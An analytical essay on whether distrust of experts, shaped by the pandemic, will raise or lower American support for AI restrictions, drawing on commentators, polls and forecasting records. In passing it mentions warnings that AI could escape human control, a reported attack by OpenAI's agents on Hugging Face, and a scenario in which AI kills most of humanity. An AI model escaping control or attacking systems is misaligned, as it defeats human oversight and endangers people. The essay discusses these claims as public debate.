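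A researcher who resigns, as Coxon did, is another kind of messenger. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", according to Fortune (2026). Cruz had strongly backed the moratorium on state AI laws a year earlier, so he was not predisposed to regulate. Fortune found the political response more bipartisan than in any of the four earlier episodes it compared. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July, and politicians may have been reacting to the attack as much as to Coxon.

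Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, thinks that admitting the danger makes the public more anxious (2026, *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*). He welcomes a pause, but asks whether anyone can develop and enforce safeguards good enough to keep AI under human control. Readers who hear from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could escape human control may reasonably wonder why he proposes only to go somewhat slower. Amodei's concession could create demand for a much harsher policy than the one he wants.

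Polls do not show a large jump in worry about AI's speed. In a Fox News poll that RealClearPolling reported in February 2026, six in ten voters thought AI was moving too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll of late September, after the warnings, 64% of adults thought so. The polls sampled different groups, and people who were already worried may have become more so, but a majority nearly as large held this view before Amodei said anything about pacing.

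Warnings of extinction may also be unpersuasive. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle with information unconnected to their own lives. Americans misjudged exponential growth in April 2020, when their forecasts of new COVID-19 cases were far too low. Within weeks, though, most people had a personal reference point for the virus. Many of them do not yet have one for AI, at least as a danger to life.

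### Sincerity and self-interest

The conservative columnist David Strom draws the most direct link to the pandemic. In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (2026), he calls alarm about AI "the COVID playbook", meaning that frightened people can be manipulated into accepting things they would normally reject. He thinks the leading AI companies want a cartel that becomes too big to fail. Palladium's *Frontier Panic* (2026) instead compares AI warnings to climate politics and describes both as claims to govern in the name of humanity's safety. If many conservatives adopt that comparison, their ratings of AI scientists could fall much further, as their ratings of climate scientists have.

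In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) considers the corporate explanations "clearly false". His first piece of evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at at least 10%. He also lists people who gave up money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million.

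His second piece of evidence that the warnings aren't marketing is that the company heads were worried long before they had companies. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology, and in 2017 he was already talking about getting rival developers to cooperate on safety.

This is a good answer to Strom on sincerity but a weaker one on regulatory capture, where companies shape rules to suit themselves. Amodei can believe his warning and still prefer rules that Anthropic can afford and Cohere can't. Alexander also overstates Hinton's independence by writing that he had no tie to a major AI company. Hinton worked at Google until he resigned.

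Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that people who warn about AI believe their own warnings, but he considers them ideologues rather than impartial experts. He writes that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clearer thinking, and that its members have talked each other into the same extreme conclusions. He expects them to want the industry to regulate itself, or at most to want governments to enforce whatever industry leaders agree on.

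Karpf's prediction was fairly good. Two days later Amodei proposed that companies agree on limits first, although he also wanted governments to require outside evaluators immediately. Karpf's explanation of where the belief comes from is less convincing, because a single online community can't easily account for the views of Hinton, or of more than half of the researchers in a survey that large.

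Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects to how readily journalists accepted the claims of Coxon, a junior researcher, and his colleague Hubinger. Ball argues that people assumed the technology's makers must know best, and that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else, helped by the myth of brilliant men whose work outsiders cannot understand. Macedo and Lee similarly complain that journalists treated epidemiologists' expertise in infection as expertise in how to live.

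Ball is right that building a system doesn't make someone an authority on the fate of humanity. But his own examples count against the idea that the industry imposed the story. He mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man worked for an AI company. The industry took up an existing fear and gave it a much larger audience.

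### The forecasting record

People can also decide whom to believe by checking whose predictions have been right. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) writes that he sided for years with people who dismissed AI as hype, until he looked at their predictions. The engineer Dan Luu had checked 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the industry, and found all but one wrong. In 2025 Zitron thought Google's target of 500 million users for Gemini was absurd, and a year later Gemini had 750 million.

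Bregman contrasts this with Kokotajlo, who correctly predicted in 2021 that within five years AI agents would use the web and finish tasks unaided, and chatbots would have hundreds of millions of regular users. Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that ends with AI killing most of humanity in 2030. Bregman reports that AI progress is now about five months ahead of that scenario.

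This is strong evidence that Kokotajlo understood where the technology was going and that AI is not a fad. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because a forecaster who correctly predicts what a system will be able to do may still be wrong about what it will do, and it is too early to test the frightening parts of the scenario. The contrast is also probably less sharp than it looks, since it compares one of the best forecasters on one side with one of the worst on the other. Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs would have been a less flattering example. A fairer test would score every dated prediction from both groups.

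### Distrust of caution and distrust of reassurance

"Distrust of experts" can push support for AI restrictions up or down, depending on what the experts have been telling people.

| Whom people distrust | Example from the pandemic | Example from AI | Likely effect on support for restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who urge caution | Officials who recommended closures | Coxon, Hinton | Lower |
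| Those who offer reassurance | Officials who vouched for the vaccines | Trump, Huang | Higher |
| Those who would run the rules | The CDC, state health officers | A new federal AI department | Lower for those rules |

During the pandemic, the same officials often gave both warnings and reassurances. Fauci urged people to keep their distance and assured them that the vaccines were safe, so someone who stopped believing him had reason to reject both messages. With AI, President Trump offers the reassurance, and the warnings come mostly from outside government. A person who learned in 2020 to doubt official statements might doubt Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax, though most Republicans trust Trump far more than they ever trusted Fauci.

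Amodei does not fit neatly into the table because he warns that AI could escape control and also says it could cure most major diseases. People may believe only the claim that matches what they already think.

Reassurance has so far not persuaded Americans. About three-quarters of AI experts expect the technology to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public, according to Feedbagel's *Pew survey reveals sharp optimism gap*. The experts' optimism is consistent with Alexander's survey, since a researcher can expect a good career and still see a 10% chance of catastrophe.

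The 2023 survey behind *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* gives a rough idea of how much each kind of distrust matters. Its results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. With other factors held constant, people who rated AI's risks one standard deviation lower were 0.49 standard deviations less supportive of a slowdown and 0.59 less supportive of a ban. People who trusted AI companies one standard deviation less were only 0.14 more supportive of a slowdown and showed no clear difference in support for a ban. These are correlations, but they suggest that persuading people the danger is exaggerated would reduce support for restrictions far more than anger at the companies would increase it.

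Discrediting the extinction warnings might not be enough to do that. Of the four risks in the survey, people were least convinced that AI would cause extinction, with an average agreement of 3.9 on a 1-to-7 scale. They were much more convinced that it might harm future generations (5.1) or people in the United States (4.9). Strom, for example, rejects the extinction warnings as manipulation but still fears that AI will let whoever controls it decide what people take to be true. He might support rules against that while opposing a development pause.

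Many voters also distrust the officials who would enforce AI rules. In the Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Karpf distrusts both the Trump administration to do so and the people warning about AI, but still wants the industry slowed, mainly through local fights over data centres. Voters who agree with him may prefer an outright local ban, which leaves officials little discretion, to a licensing office that a president could fill with allies.
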